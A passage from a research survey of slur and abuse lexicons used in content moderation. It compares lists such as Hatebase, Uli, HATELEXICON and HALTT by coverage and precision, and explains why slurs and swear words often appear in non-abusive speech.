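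Wiegand and colleagues compared their lists with others by building a classifier on each, training it on one set of posts and testing it on another. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100. These are the averages for Wikipedia comments:

| Word list | Single words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded list | 2,989 | 72 |
| Rated words only | 551 | 66 |
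| Wiktionary's derogatory terms | 1,609 | 50 |
| Hatebase | 430 | 46 |
| No list; same label for every comment | – | 47 |

The 551 rated words did much better than a list three times as long, which suggests that being strict about which words to include matters more than length. Part of the expanded list's lead may come from how the researchers used it, because they gave its classifier a ranking of the words by how confidently the software had judged them abusive. For most of the other lists, they only counted matches.

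New insults keep appearing, and the researchers give "remoaner", for someone who complains about Brexit, as a recent example. Their software could in principle be rerun on a newer copy of Wiktionary, but it would find only words that volunteers had already added.

### Asking the people whom the words target

Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation, develops Uli, a browser plug-in that hides abuse from the person who installs it, and maintains a list of slurs for it. According to *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023), the project began in 2021 with interviews and group discussions involving more than thirty activists and researchers who work on gender and minority rights in South Asia. The first slurs on the list came from this group.

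The participants were not worried that the tool would sometimes hide harmless posts, because they saw its purpose as protecting the person under attack. A platform that uses the same words to delete posts for everyone can't rely on that reasoning. This difference matters because the list is publicly available for others to use, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which has recognised Uli since August 2024.

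Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed Tattle's work for eight months in 2024. By then the list had over 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. In April, Tattle ran weekly online sessions with four feminist media organisations. Each hour-long session had eight to ten contributors, who talked in small groups and then added and labelled slurs together in a shared spreadsheet.

Contributors record how severe a slur is, why it is a problem and whether people use it casually. Few lists record casual use, but it is useful to know because words used casually are the most likely to cause false positives. Contributors also assign categories, including gender, religion, sexual identity, ethnicity, class, political affiliation and caste. Hatebase's seven target attributes do not include caste, so a list that copied them would have no obvious category for caste slurs.

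Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* describes two years of such sessions. The work is slow, and 650 entries come to only about 160 per language. Local variation makes the gaps larger. In Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024), Dharini Priscilla, who labelled Tamil words, says that many Tamil slurs differ from city to city. Uli's users can fill some gaps by adding words. The project is still active, and Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026) describes a website redesign that will make the slurs easier to browse.

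Another team applied a similar idea in four countries. Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023), in *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, paid 13 people in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to list words that often appear in hateful posts. Contributors could find the words however they liked. They labelled each one as a slur, as the name of a targeted group or as neutral, and could combine labels. The result, HATELEXICON, includes entries like these:

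| Country | Term | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | peaceful | Slur | Muslims |
| Germany | Flüchtling | Target | Refugee |
| Germany | Schwule | Target and slur | Gay people, who also use it for themselves |
| Kenya | wakalee | Target | The Kalenjin ethnic group |
| Brazil | hora | Neutral | Hour |

Local contributors can catch words like "peaceful", which a classifier that starts with negative words would miss, as would an outsider reading Indian posts. The "target" label is also useful because it lets a compiler record that "refugee" often occurs in hateful posts without calling the word itself a slur, as Hatebase mistakenly did with "India".

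The sizes of the four lists reflect the contributors more than the countries. Two people in Kenya produced 116 terms, while four in Germany produced 50. Three in Brazil produced 45, of which only 11 were slurs. Other contributors from the same country checked each term, so each term from Kenya had only one checker. Maronikolakis and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are incomplete.

Even a short list can help when labelled examples are scarce. A classifier trained on 96 Hindi tweets scored an F1 of 52 when tweets containing a slur or group name from HATELEXICON were chosen first, compared with 46 when the tweets were chosen at random. In German the gain was smaller, from 53 to 55.

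### Filtering old lists with language models

Franzese and colleagues used language models to narrow existing lists down to words that have gained a derogatory sense but kept a harmless one. These words are the hardest for a filter to handle. The resulting lexicon, HALTT, appeared in November 2026.

They began by merging nine lists, including HurtLex, Hatebase, Weaponized Word and Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon. The lists had 30,062 entries in total and 21,263 after merging, so at least 12,464 words, well over half, were on only one list. Some of those may be variant spellings or plurals, but two researchers who choose different respected lexicons could still be searching for largely different words.

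| Step | Words left | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge nine lists | 21,263 | Duplicates |
| Tidy the entries | 6,696 | Words under four letters, plurals, and words without a usable Wiktionary entry |
| Check senses and frequency | 2,503 | Words without both a derogatory and a neutral sense, words with over 30 definitions, and very rare or very common words |
| Show the definitions to a small model | 522 | Words that the model did not find both offensive and harmless |
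| Ask two larger models about past and present | 23 | Words that the two models did not both identify as having changed |
| Check by hand | 19 | "Simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan" |

To pass the frequency check, a word had to occur at least four times in a collection of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and at least four times in a collection of online posts from 2001 to 2024.

Next, they showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, each word's definitions but hid the word itself, so that the model could not rely on the word's current reputation. They asked it whether at least one meaning was offensive and at least one was not. The model rejected 79% of the words.

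That result is odd, because the previous step had already required each word to have a sense that Wiktionary tagged as derogatory or offensive and another that was neutral. If the tags were right, the model should have accepted nearly every word. It accepted 97% when the researchers added sample quotations and two worked examples, but they judged that version too lenient and chose the stricter one. They then read the definitions of a sample of words to confirm that each word had both kinds of meaning, but the paper doesn't estimate how many suitable words the model rejected.

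To find words whose reputation had changed, the researchers gave the remaining 522 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model picked out the hateful words twice, once in the role of a linguist from the early 20th century and once as a modern specialist in online abuse. The researchers counted a word as possibly changed if a model picked it in one role but not the other.

The answers varied widely from run to run. Two runs of the same model shared about 20% of their words on average, and some runs shared almost no words with the rest. A run of one model and a run of the other shared about 5%.

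The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and pooled its answers, which gave 48 words from Pro and 36 from Flash. They kept the 23 words in both pools. Pooling raised the overlap to 38% (23 of the 61 different words), but it also made the test less strict, since a word qualified if each model picked it just once in ten runs.

They then manually checked the 23 words that both models had chosen, reading the definitions and up to ten examples of each word from each collection. They removed four, or about one in six.

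Franzese and colleagues also tracked five control words: "karen", "snowflake", "ratchet", "shill" and "thuggish". All five were in the final 19, which they take as a sign that the filters kept genuine cases. This is weak evidence at best, because they had picked the five as textbook examples, which a model is especially likely to recognise. Their prompt for the historical role also named "snowflake" as a word that was not offensive at the time, which gave the model half of the answer for that word.

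The 19 words include "pansy", "curry", "swine" and "scab". Not all are strictly slurs, since "swine" can insult anyone. At least one error also remained after the manual check. The lexicon lists "knacker", a buyer of worn-out horses, but the published word counts are for "knocker".

All 19 words changed from harmless to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, old newspapers, which seldom printed slurs. The method was therefore unlikely to find a former insult that the targeted group has since reclaimed.

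### The lists compared

| List | Maker | Method | Size | Languages | Target labels | Sense labels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | The Sentinel Project | Volunteers with citations | 2,589 (2025 count) | Over 95 | Yes | Short definition | Retired in 2022; archive online |
| HurtLex | University of Turin | Linguist's dictionary, machine-assisted translation | 1,072 Italian words; 3,114 Greek entries | 53 | Partial | Partial | On GitHub |
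| No Swearing | – | Public list | 298 swear words | English | – | – | In research use in 2022 |
| Dirty Words | Shutterstock | Company filter list | – | Several | No | No | Public; widely used |
| Abusive-word lexicon | Wiegand and colleagues | Human ratings, then a classifier | 551 rated; 2,989 expanded | English | No | No | On GitHub |
| Uli | Tattle | Sessions with activists, researchers and media groups | Over 650 (2024) | Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Indian English | Yes | Notes on meaning and casual use | Active |
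| HATELEXICON | Maronikolakis and colleagues | Paid local contributors | 261 | Portuguese, English, German, Hindi, Swahili | In descriptions | Slur, target or neutral | Published in 2023 |
| Weaponized Word | Weaponized Word | – | 233 | – | – | – | Online in 2024 |
| HALTT | Franzese and colleagues | Older lists, filtered with language models | 19 | English | No | Yes | Released in 2026 |

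## How much abuse does a word list catch, and how much else?

A slur lexicon's coverage of words is the share of slurs in use that it lists. Its coverage of texts is the share of abusive texts that contain a listed word, which is also the recall of a filter that flags every text containing one. The two can differ widely. A list of every English slur would still miss abuse such as "their days are numbered". A list of only the twenty most common slurs might catch most of the abuse that contains a slur.

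### Coverage of words

Nobody has a complete record of the slurs in use, so researchers have to look for missing words in real posts. Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017), in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, searched 10 million random tweets from October 2016. They chose 20 slurs they considered reliable and treated any tweet containing one as hateful. Their software then picked out words that were over 100 times as common in those tweets as in tweets generally, used them to find more hateful tweets, and repeated the process. A classifier running alongside it could add hateful tweets that contained none of the words.

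After four rounds, the software had learned 306 words, of which only 45 (15%) were in existing slur databases. That figure understates how well the databases covered slurs, because the researchers counted only 86 of the 261 missing words as strong slurs. The other 175 came from discussions of identity and politics, such as "supremacist". If all 45 known words were slurs, the databases contained 45 of 131 slurs, or about a third. Including the 20 starting words, which came from such databases, raises the share to 43%. The starting words were also among the most common slurs on Twitter, so the databases probably covered a larger share of slur uses than of distinct slurs.

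A list's length is a poor guide to its coverage. Ali and colleagues started with 16,376 entries from six popular lists, including Hatebase and HurtLex. After they removed duplicates, words from other languages, and words that were too general or ambiguous, 749 entries remained, fewer than one in twenty. Their entry count for one of the six, Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon, included the words that raters had judged not to be abusive.

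### One list and three datasets

Measuring coverage of texts requires posts that people have already labelled. Yin and Zubiaga searched three sets of labelled tweets for the keywords they had taken from Hatebase and No Swearing. The sets were AbuseEval, which contains tweets relabelled by Caselli and colleagues, and Davidson and Founta, which are named after their lead researchers. Most datasets only separate abuse from everything else, but these three also have a category for posts that are offensive but not abusive.

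The original labels differed, so Yin and Zubiaga translated them:

| Dataset | Counted as abuse | Counted as offensive | Counted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Abusive | Offensive but not abusive | Neither |
| Davidson | Hate speech | Offensive but not hate speech | Neither |
| Founta | Hate speech | "Abusive", which included offensive posts | Normal posts and spam |

"Abuse" therefore covers only hate speech in Davidson and Founta, which is narrower than in AbuseEval. A vicious insult unrelated to the victim's group can count as abuse in AbuseEval but only as offensive in the other two.

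These are the counts:

| Dataset | Keyword? | Abuse | Offensive | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Yes | 764 | 707 | 583 | 2,054 |
| | No | 2,163 | 1,006 | 8,877 | 12,046 |
| Davidson | Yes | 1,408 | 19,163 | 3,992 | 24,563 |
| | No | 22 | 27 | 171 | 220 |
| Founta | Yes | 2,673 | 23,755 | 5,517 | 31,945 |
| | No | 2,292 | 3,395 | 62,364 | 68,051 |

Yin and Zubiaga collected these numbers to study the datasets, but the same numbers also show how the list would perform as a detector that flags every post with a keyword. In AbuseEval, for example, 764 of the 2,927 abusive tweets contain a keyword, so recall is 26%. The detector would flag 2,054 tweets in total, so precision is 37%.

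| | AbuseEval | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looking for abuse only** | | | |
| Recall | 26% | 98% | 54% |
| Precision | 37% | 6% | 8% |
| Precision if every post were flagged | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| **Looking for abuse or offensive language** | | | |
| Recall | 32% | 99.8% | 82% |
| Precision | 72% | 84% | 83% |
| Precision if every post were flagged | 33% | 83% | 32% |

The list detects abuse poorly in all three datasets. In AbuseEval, it misses nearly three-quarters of the abusive tweets, and most of the tweets it flags are not abusive. In Founta, about eleven of every twelve flagged tweets are not hate speech. In Davidson, flagging every tweet would give slightly higher precision (5.8%) than using the list (5.7%).

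If offensive language counts as a correct match, precision rises to between 72% and 84%, partly because the list includes swear words, which can make a tweet offensive without making it abusive. The higher figures are relevant to a children's forum, which might want to hide all such posts, but a platform that bans only hate speech should use the lower ones. In Davidson, though, flagging every tweet would also achieve almost exactly 84%.

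The list also flags 583 normal tweets in AbuseEval (6% of the normal tweets in that dataset), 5,517 in Founta (8%) and 3,992 in Davidson (96%).

### Why recall in Davidson is circular

The recall of 98% partly reflects how the tweets were collected. Davidson's team searched Twitter for words on Hatebase, then added other tweets by the same users. Yin and Zubiaga then searched this dataset for words on Hatebase. Abusive tweets without a listed word had little chance of entering the dataset, which helps explain why only 22 were counted as misses.

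The figure for Founta is also partly circular, because its compilers searched with both Hatebase and No Swearing. They did so only to enrich a random sample, which is why two-thirds of the tweets contain no keyword, but the true recall for hate speech is still probably below 54%.

AbuseEval is the fairest test of the three because its tweets came from searches for less hostile phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control". But the 26% recall on AbuseEval is for a broader kind of abuse, including personal attacks that can be made without a slur. The gap between 26% and 54% therefore reflects differences in definitions as well as in searches. It may also reflect the labelling, since Founta's annotators relied more heavily on keywords when deciding what was hateful.

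### What happens on random posts

Unlike the other three datasets, the one in *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) resembles the posts that a moderator sees, at least on Twitter. It contains 240,000 tweets drawn at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022, excluding retweets, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

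On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 1.7% for India, 1.0% for German, 0.4% for English and 0.2% for Kenya. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. Twitter might have removed some hate speech before the researchers' source collected it, but it had little time to do so, because the source collected tweets ten minutes after they were posted.

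Such low rates make precision much worse. Suppose that a filter checks 10,000 random posts, of which 300 are abusive or offensive. That is a generous assumption, because the usual estimate for offensive language is under 3%. If the list matches the same proportions as in AbuseEval, the result is:

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or offensive | 300 | 95 (32%) |
| Normal | 9,700 | 598 (6%) |

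Only 95 of the 693 flagged posts are abusive, so precision falls from 72% to 14%. This calculation assumes that keywords are as common in ordinary posts as in AbuseEval's normal tweets, which may not be true. But even if they were half as common, precision would only be about 24%.

A stricter list can do much better. Gao and colleagues also searched 62 million random tweets from around the 2016 US election for their 20 starting words and the words their software had learned. They flagged 261,183 tweets, about 0.4%, and found that 56.5% of a random sample of 1,000 were hateful. They had avoided ambiguous starting words, including "bitch" and "gypsy", and had not added a general list of swear words. Their definition of hate speech also raised this share, because it included tweets that discussed or paraphrased someone else's hateful remark. A tweet describing abuse its writer had received could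 therefore count as a correct match.

Recall was about 40%, but this is a rough estimate. The researchers estimated the total number of hateful tweets from a random sample of 5,000, of which they labelled 31 (about 0.6%) as hateful. With so few, sampling error alone could put recall anywhere from about 27% to 57%. Even at 57%, a list made from the previous weeks' tweets would have missed over 40% of the hate speech.

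Trained detectors also perform poorly on random posts. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers, Google's Perspective service and two small language models. They measured average precision, which summarises a detector's precision as it goes from catching only the most obvious hate speech to catching all of it. Across the systems, average precision was 87.2% on sentences written to test detectors, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The figures describe systems available in 2024, not the best models of 2026, but they show how far a score on a research dataset can overstate performance on ordinary tweets.

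The researchers also estimated how many tweets human moderators would have to review if the best of these systems selected them. To catch over 80% of hate speech, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. If they read only 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% of hate speech in most languages and countries. The word list in the example above flags 7% of posts for review and finds about a third of the abusive and offensive ones. The comparison is loose because hate speech is a different target from abusive and offensive posts, but the list seems to use moderators' time less efficiently.

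### Gaps by language

A list's recall is limited by its vocabulary, and for many languages the vocabulary is tiny. In *SWSR*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a Chinese lexicon for studying sexism. They found 39 Chinese terms in Hatebase and used 29. They took another 599 from Wikipedia's page on Chinese profanity, 1,014 from a dataset of profane sentences, and 1,240 from a public list of sexual terms. After merging these and adding common misspellings and similar words, they had 3,016 terms, about a hundred times as many as they had used from Hatebase.

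The longer list's most frequent entries in the team's data included the ordinary words for "discrimination", "dog" and "donkey". "Donkey" is listed because "marriage donkey" is an insult for a wife who is supposedly too foolish to notice how badly marriage treats her. Some of the team's annotators didn't know the expression. But a filter that matches "donkey" by itself will also find people talking about animals. When the researchers gave the list to eight classifiers as extra information, four improved slightly, three got worse and one stayed the same.

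Native speakers can fill some of the gaps. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) used existing lists from Hatebase and the non-profit PeaceTech Lab only as a starting point for collecting tweets in 15 African languages. Native speakers checked the entries and suggested more. The team also asked social media influencers to invite their followers to submit words through an anonymous form. Even then, the team had 626 hateful or abusive keywords for Kinyarwanda but only 36 for Swahili, which far more people speak.

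Identifying each tweet's language was another obstacle. Twitter's search tools supported only two of the 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, and existing language detectors were often inaccurate on African social media posts. The team had to build its own detector to separate tweets in different languages that shared the same words.

### Gaps by country

Words also change meaning between regions that share a language. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. When Muhammad and colleagues searched for Hausa tweets with hateful and abusive keywords, most of the tweets in a trial sample were neutral, partly because of words like this. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Languages to Geographies* that a short form of "Pakistani" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain, so a single list for all English will be wrong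 about that word in one of the two countries.

Other slurs are specific to one country and easy for outsiders to miss. The list of Nigerian slurs in *NaijaHate* (2024) includes "baby factory", used against Igbo people, and a word that blends "Fulani" with "animal". A list with only the separate words "baby" and "factory" would be useless for finding the phrase, and exact matching on "animal" would miss the blended word.

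Researchers may not notice such gaps because the test data has similar ones. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau and colleagues worked out the users' countries for about 50,000 tweets from English hate speech datasets. The United States and Britain were heavily over-represented relative to their shares of the world's English speakers. A list that performs well on those datasets may therefore perform badly in Nigeria or India.

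However, detectors do not always work better for English speakers in richer countries. On HateDay, the best detector for India had an average precision of 42.9%, against 12.3% for the United States. Hate speech was more common in the Indian sample, which makes a high score easier to get. Tonneau and colleagues also suggest that the research datasets for India concentrate on the groups that Indian tweets attack.

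### Gaps by targeted group

Politics is the clearest example of a neglected target. Attacks on political groups accounted for up to 66% of the hate speech in HateDay's German tweets, and they made up a larger share of hate speech in two-thirds of the samples than in research datasets. Detectors were especially likely to miss these attacks. In 10 of the 12 samples, they made up a larger share of the missed hate speech than of all hate speech, while the opposite was true of attacks on race in 8 of the 12.

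Hatebase is unlikely to help detect attacks on political groups, because political affiliation is not among its seven target attributes. Many definitions of hate speech do not protect supporters of a party, so whether this is a gap depends on the definition used. But under any definition, a list of group slurs would miss one of HateDay's examples, "Greens are vermin", unless the list also included "vermin".

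The most common targets of hate speech vary by place. In the Indian sample, 41% of hate speech targeted religion, mostly by attacking Muslims, while none did in the Kenyan sample. Attacks on caste appeared only in the Indian sample. In AfriHate, politics was the most common target in Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Oromo and Tigrinya, while ethnicity was the most common in Swahili. Some of these differences come from the keywords and accounts the researchers searched, but a single international list with the same emphasis everywhere would still suit some countries better than others.

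Small groups are also easy to overlook. *NaijaHate* considered 27 community words for finding relevant tweets and kept 14. The dropped words included the names of the Tiv, Ijaw and Berom peoples, each with a frequency below 0.01% in the paper's Twitter data. Leaving out rare words is a sensible way to save effort, but it gives researchers fewer chances to discover the slurs used against those groups.

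### Gaps in spelling and wording

Exact matching misses listed words that are misspelled, whether by accident or to avoid a filter. Ali and colleagues found altered spellings and added punctuation in tweets from 2021 and 2022. The people who compile a list can add variant spellings, as Jiang and colleagues did, or a program can convert posts to standard spelling before matching. Either method can create new false positives when a variant of a slur is also a harmless word or a name.

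In some languages, people normally spell the same word in different ways. Moroccan Arabic is written in both Arabic and Latin letters, so a list in one script will miss slurs written in the other. Many African social media users also mix languages within a post, and a program that assigns one language to the whole post may check it against the wrong list.

Single-word lists can also miss insults made by combining harmless words. De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018), in *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, studied eight collections of extremist, racist and sexist posts and found phrases such as "fat Muslim smurf". None of those words belongs on a slur list. A compiler could add the whole phrase, but the next person to post an insult will probably choose a different one. De Smedt and colleagues concluded that the variety of such combinations appears to be infinite.

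### New words and coded words

People also invent insults after a list is finished. De Smedt and colleagues collected Dutch tweets from September 2017 to August 2018, using established slurs as search terms, and noticed the spread of *kansparel*, roughly "pearl of opportunity", as a sarcastic name for an immigrant. The searches found it because people who used the new word also used old slurs. This method would be slower to find a new insult among people who had stopped using the listed slurs.

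Some users choose new words to defeat moderation. In 2016, members of the online forum 4chan began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, using "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. Adding "Google" to a word filter would be impractical, because nearly every match would be a false positive. Dog whistles cause the same difficulty. Franzese and colleagues note that people who use them are often deliberately ambiguous, so that they can deny the hostile meaning if anyone objects. Even someone who reads the whole post may be unable to tell what the writer meant.

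Ali and colleagues updated their 749-word list using their software, which looks for words used in similar ways to known slurs. Human reviewers rejected 36% of its suggestions. The most productive version brought the list to 1,433 words. With the longer list, a classifier tested on Founta's tweets improved its recall for hateful and abusive posts from 74% to 93%, and its precision from 74% to 86%.

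This is good evidence that the original list was incomplete, but not that it had become outdated, since the tweets in Founta dated from 2016 and 2017. Ali and colleagues also report that classifiers trained on Davidson fell from 90% accuracy to 76% on Founta, and attribute the drop to changes in language. However, the two datasets appeared only about a year apart, and their different label definitions could explain much of the drop.

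Adding newer words to the longer list improved its coverage of current slang, but also gave a detector using it new ways to flag jokes. The researchers ran this detector on 76,378 random tweets from 2021 and 2022 and compared it with a commercial moderation service. It flagged 65 tweets that the service had not, mostly because of newer terms such as "sigma", "karen" and "thot", an insult for a promiscuous woman. But the researchers' examples of these successes include "typical sigma behavior" and a tweet whose author calls themselves "your local thot", neither of which is obviously hateful.

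Tests that vary the date of the posts give better evidence of ageing. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers' F1 scores dropped by more than 10–15% on posts written long after their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on changing hate speech and found that their results did not match those on fixed test sets. A lexicon's score on a 2017 dataset may therefore stay the same for years while its coverage of new posts declines.

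## Why do slurs and swear words appear in speech that is not abusive?

People use listed words for many purposes besides abuse. *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) sorts nearly 40,000 Reddit comments containing slurs by how the commenter used the slur. Most of the examples below come from that paper. The two examples of swearing are tweets from *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2020).

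| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Homonym in the same language | "transmissions are beautiful pieces of engineering, why not have a [t-slur] tattoo?" |
| Homonym in another language | The Breton word "broad", meaning "nation" |
| Quotation | "de [n-word] woman is de mule uh de world", a line from a novel by Zora Neale Hurston |
| Discussion of the word | "You could call someone a [f-slur] in the 70s and 80s" |
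| Recollection of abuse | "I get called a [f-slur]", from a student describing what happens at school |
| Counter-speech, which objects to someone else's abuse | "[t-slur] is a slur please don't use it" |
| Sarcasm | "apparently [f-slur] all of a sudden isn't a slur used against homosexuals" |
| Reclaimed use | "He makes me feel like a silly [f-slur] all over again" |
| Swearing for emphasis | "I was definitely drunk as shit" |
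| Friendly swearing | "you know how to brighten up my shitty day" |

Some of these posts are still rude, and an annotator could reasonably label "drunk as shit" as offensive, but none of the writers is attacking anyone.

### Homonyms

Homonyms are the simplest case, because the writer isn't using the slur. Car enthusiasts shorten "transmission" to a word spelled like the t-slur, and skateboarders use the same spelling for "transition", the curved part of a ramp. The f-slur is also the name of a British meatball, and its short form means a cigarette in Britain and Australia. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, includes a tweet that uses the word in this sense, about smoking 20 cigarettes at once.

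Some listed words nearly always appear as harmless homonyms. In *Why Swear?*, Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) studied tweets containing words from the No Swearing list. They found that "mick" was never vulgar and that 97.5% of the uses of "cracker" were not vulgar, presumably because people were writing about men called Mick and things to eat. The researchers had already removed 82 ambiguous words, so the full list would produce more such matches. Pamungkas and colleagues used the same list but dropped "ho", which was mostly short for "how" in their tweets, and "hard on", which also matches "working hard on this task".

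Homonyms can outnumber the intended matches. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) searched film subtitles, Reddit posts and podcast transcripts for queer slang and found 197,958 examples. Most used the word in its everyday sense, because the slang includes common words such as "mother" and "read". Only about 15% of the terms were slurs or potentially offensive, but a slur list that contains "pancake" will also match everyday uses of the word.

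### Swearing without abuse

Swearing alone is common enough to cause many false positives. Pamungkas and colleagues cite an earlier study that found swear words in 7.7% of random tweets. The usual estimate for offensive language is under 3% of posts, so most posts with a swear word apparently don't count as offensive.

Holgate and colleagues asked seven people to judge why the author had used each of 8,524 swear words in 7,800 tweets. These are the results, with examples that all use the word "ass":

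| Purpose | Share of swear words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | 29.8% | "today is a good ass day" |
| Expressing emotion | 24.8% | "a pain in the ass" |
| Manner of speaking | 17.0% | "save my ass on these exams" |
| Aggression | 15.2% | "You are an ass" |
| Not vulgar | 8.2% | The film title *Kick-Ass 2* |
| Signalling group identity | 4.7% | "a group of ass kickers" |

In tweets from Americans who had answered an online survey, only about one swear word in seven was used aggressively. The researchers had not searched for quarrels or controversial topics.

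Pamungkas and colleagues found a larger share of abuse. They took 1,320 tweets from the 13,240 that Caselli and colleagues relabelled, and judged each of the 1,511 swear words separately, since one tweet can contain both abusive and non-abusive swearing. They labelled 620 (41%) as abusive and 891 (59%) as not abusive. Even in tweets that earlier annotators had labelled offensive, 728 swear words were not abusive and 568 were.

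The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they used different kinds of tweets. Pamungkas and colleagues took theirs from a dataset built for studying offensive language, which is likely to contain more arguments than ordinary timelines. They also seem to have set a fairly low threshold for calling swearing abusive, since one of their examples is "bullshit there's rich liberals too". In ordinary posts, the share of swearing that is abusive may be closer to Holgate and colleagues' 15%.

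The choice of word is some evidence of the writer's purpose, but often not enough to tell whether a use is abusive. In the tweets Pamungkas and colleagues studied, "asshole" was abusive in 90% of its uses and "damn" in only 19%. The three most common words, "shit", "ass" and "f\*ck", were abusive between 34% and 40% of the time, so a filter that flagged every use of them would be wrong more often than right.

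Small differences in a word's form can matter too. In Holgate and colleagues' data, "bitch" was aggressive in 58% of its uses, while 89% of the uses of "bitches" signalled group identity. A program that reduces both words to the same stem would lose that difference.

People with strong relationships often swear at each other to signal informality or intimacy, with no wish to offend, according to research cited in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021). Outsiders may read the same words as hostile because they can't see the relationship. Offensive words also appear without offensive intent in Arabic, and the annotation guidelines in *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) allow tweets that use them this way to count as clean.

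### Using a word and mentioning it

Slurs are harder to excuse than swear words because they insult a whole group, not only the person addressed. Philosophers of language distinguish between *using* a word to talk about what it stands for and *mentioning* it to talk about the word itself. "Limeys drink tea" uses "limey", a mild slur for an English person, while "'Limey' has five letters" mentions it.

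Direct quotation, discussion of a slur and most counter-speech are mentions. Someone who writes "[t-slur] is a slur please don't use it" is talking about the word, not calling anyone by it. A recollection such as "he called me a [f-slur]" is similar, but people rarely put the slur in quotation marks, so software can't rely on punctuation to find mentions.

A speaker who reports someone else's insult may still be using it, not just mentioning it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example "Sue said that that asshole Steve is on time today". Most listeners will think the speaker is insulting Steve too, even if the insult was originally Sue's. If the speaker put Sue's words in quotation marks, the insult would be attributed only to Sue.

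Negating a sentence does not always remove the insult either. "Steve is not a bastard" does not insult Steve, but "Mary isn't a Limey, she's Australian" denies only that Mary is English and still expresses contempt for English people. A filter that ignored any slur after "not" or "said" would therefore skip harmless posts but also miss some abuse.

Mentioning a slur can also hurt listeners. Croom writes in a paper on the linguistics of slurs that merely hearing someone mention the n-word can make a listener feel complicit in something terrible. A moderator may therefore have reason to mask a quoted slur even when the person quoting it is blameless. Masking the word is much milder than deleting the post or punishing its author.

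### Hom's conditions

Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, set out nine conditions that a theory of racial slurs should satisfy. In Kurrek and colleagues' summary, they are roughly these:

1. Slurs have derogatory force, meaning that they convey contempt.
2. Some slurs have more force than others.
3. The force does not depend on what the speaker believes or intends.
4. Slurs are generally taboo.
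5. They contribute to the meaning of a sentence, and so to whether it is true.
6. Their force can change over time.
7. The targeted group can reclaim them.
8. People can also use them in ways that are neither derogatory nor reclaimed.
9. The explanation should extend to other insulting words.

People can reclaim a slur even though its force doesn't depend on the speaker's intention. Hom argues that a slur gets its meaning from the discriminatory practices and stereotypes directed at a group. One well-meaning speaker can't change those. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who uses a slur for Italians while declaring that they are his favourite people on Earth. The remark is still offensive, even if his affection is sincere.

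Reclamation is different because many people take part in it. Members of a group can establish a new use of a word that others come to recognise, as they did with "queer", which now appears in the names of university courses. Reclamation depends on this shared convention, which one speaker cannot create just by announcing a new meaning.

This affects how researchers label posts. The man who loves Italians intends no harm, so his remark is not abuse under definitions that require intent, but it is derogatory on Hom's account. Two annotators can both understand such a post and still disagree about it if one judges the speaker and the other judges the word.

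### Forty thousand Reddit comments

Kurrek and colleagues based their categories on Hom's distinction between derogatory uses, reclaimed uses and uses that are neither. They added a category for homonyms after reading Reddit comments. They then searched Reddit comments from October 2007 to September 2019 for the f-slur, the n-word, the t-slur and their plurals, and found 2.6 million comments containing these words.

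Random sampling from these comments would have produced few examples of rare uses such as reclamation. The researchers therefore looked for three kinds of community:

| Kind of community | Examples |
|---|---|
| Supportive of the targeted group | lgbt, BlackPeopleTwitter, asktransgender |
| Hostile to it | 4chan, The_Donald, MGTOW |
| General discussion | funny, politics, AskReddit |

They also removed comments by bots, limited the number of comments from any one author, and dropped the shortest quarter and the longest quarter. That left 40,000 comments by 37,133 people in 2,704 communities.

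The researchers chose 20 annotators of varied ethnicity, gender and sexuality from 412 applicants. The annotators attended four training sessions over two days, with practice rounds followed by discussion. Two annotators, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, then labelled each comment. When they disagreed, the researchers chose the label.

After the team removed 189 unusable comments, 39,811 were left:

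| Category | Comments | Share | Pair disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% | 9% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | 16,729 | 42.0% | 35% |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 5.0% | 32% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% | 68% |

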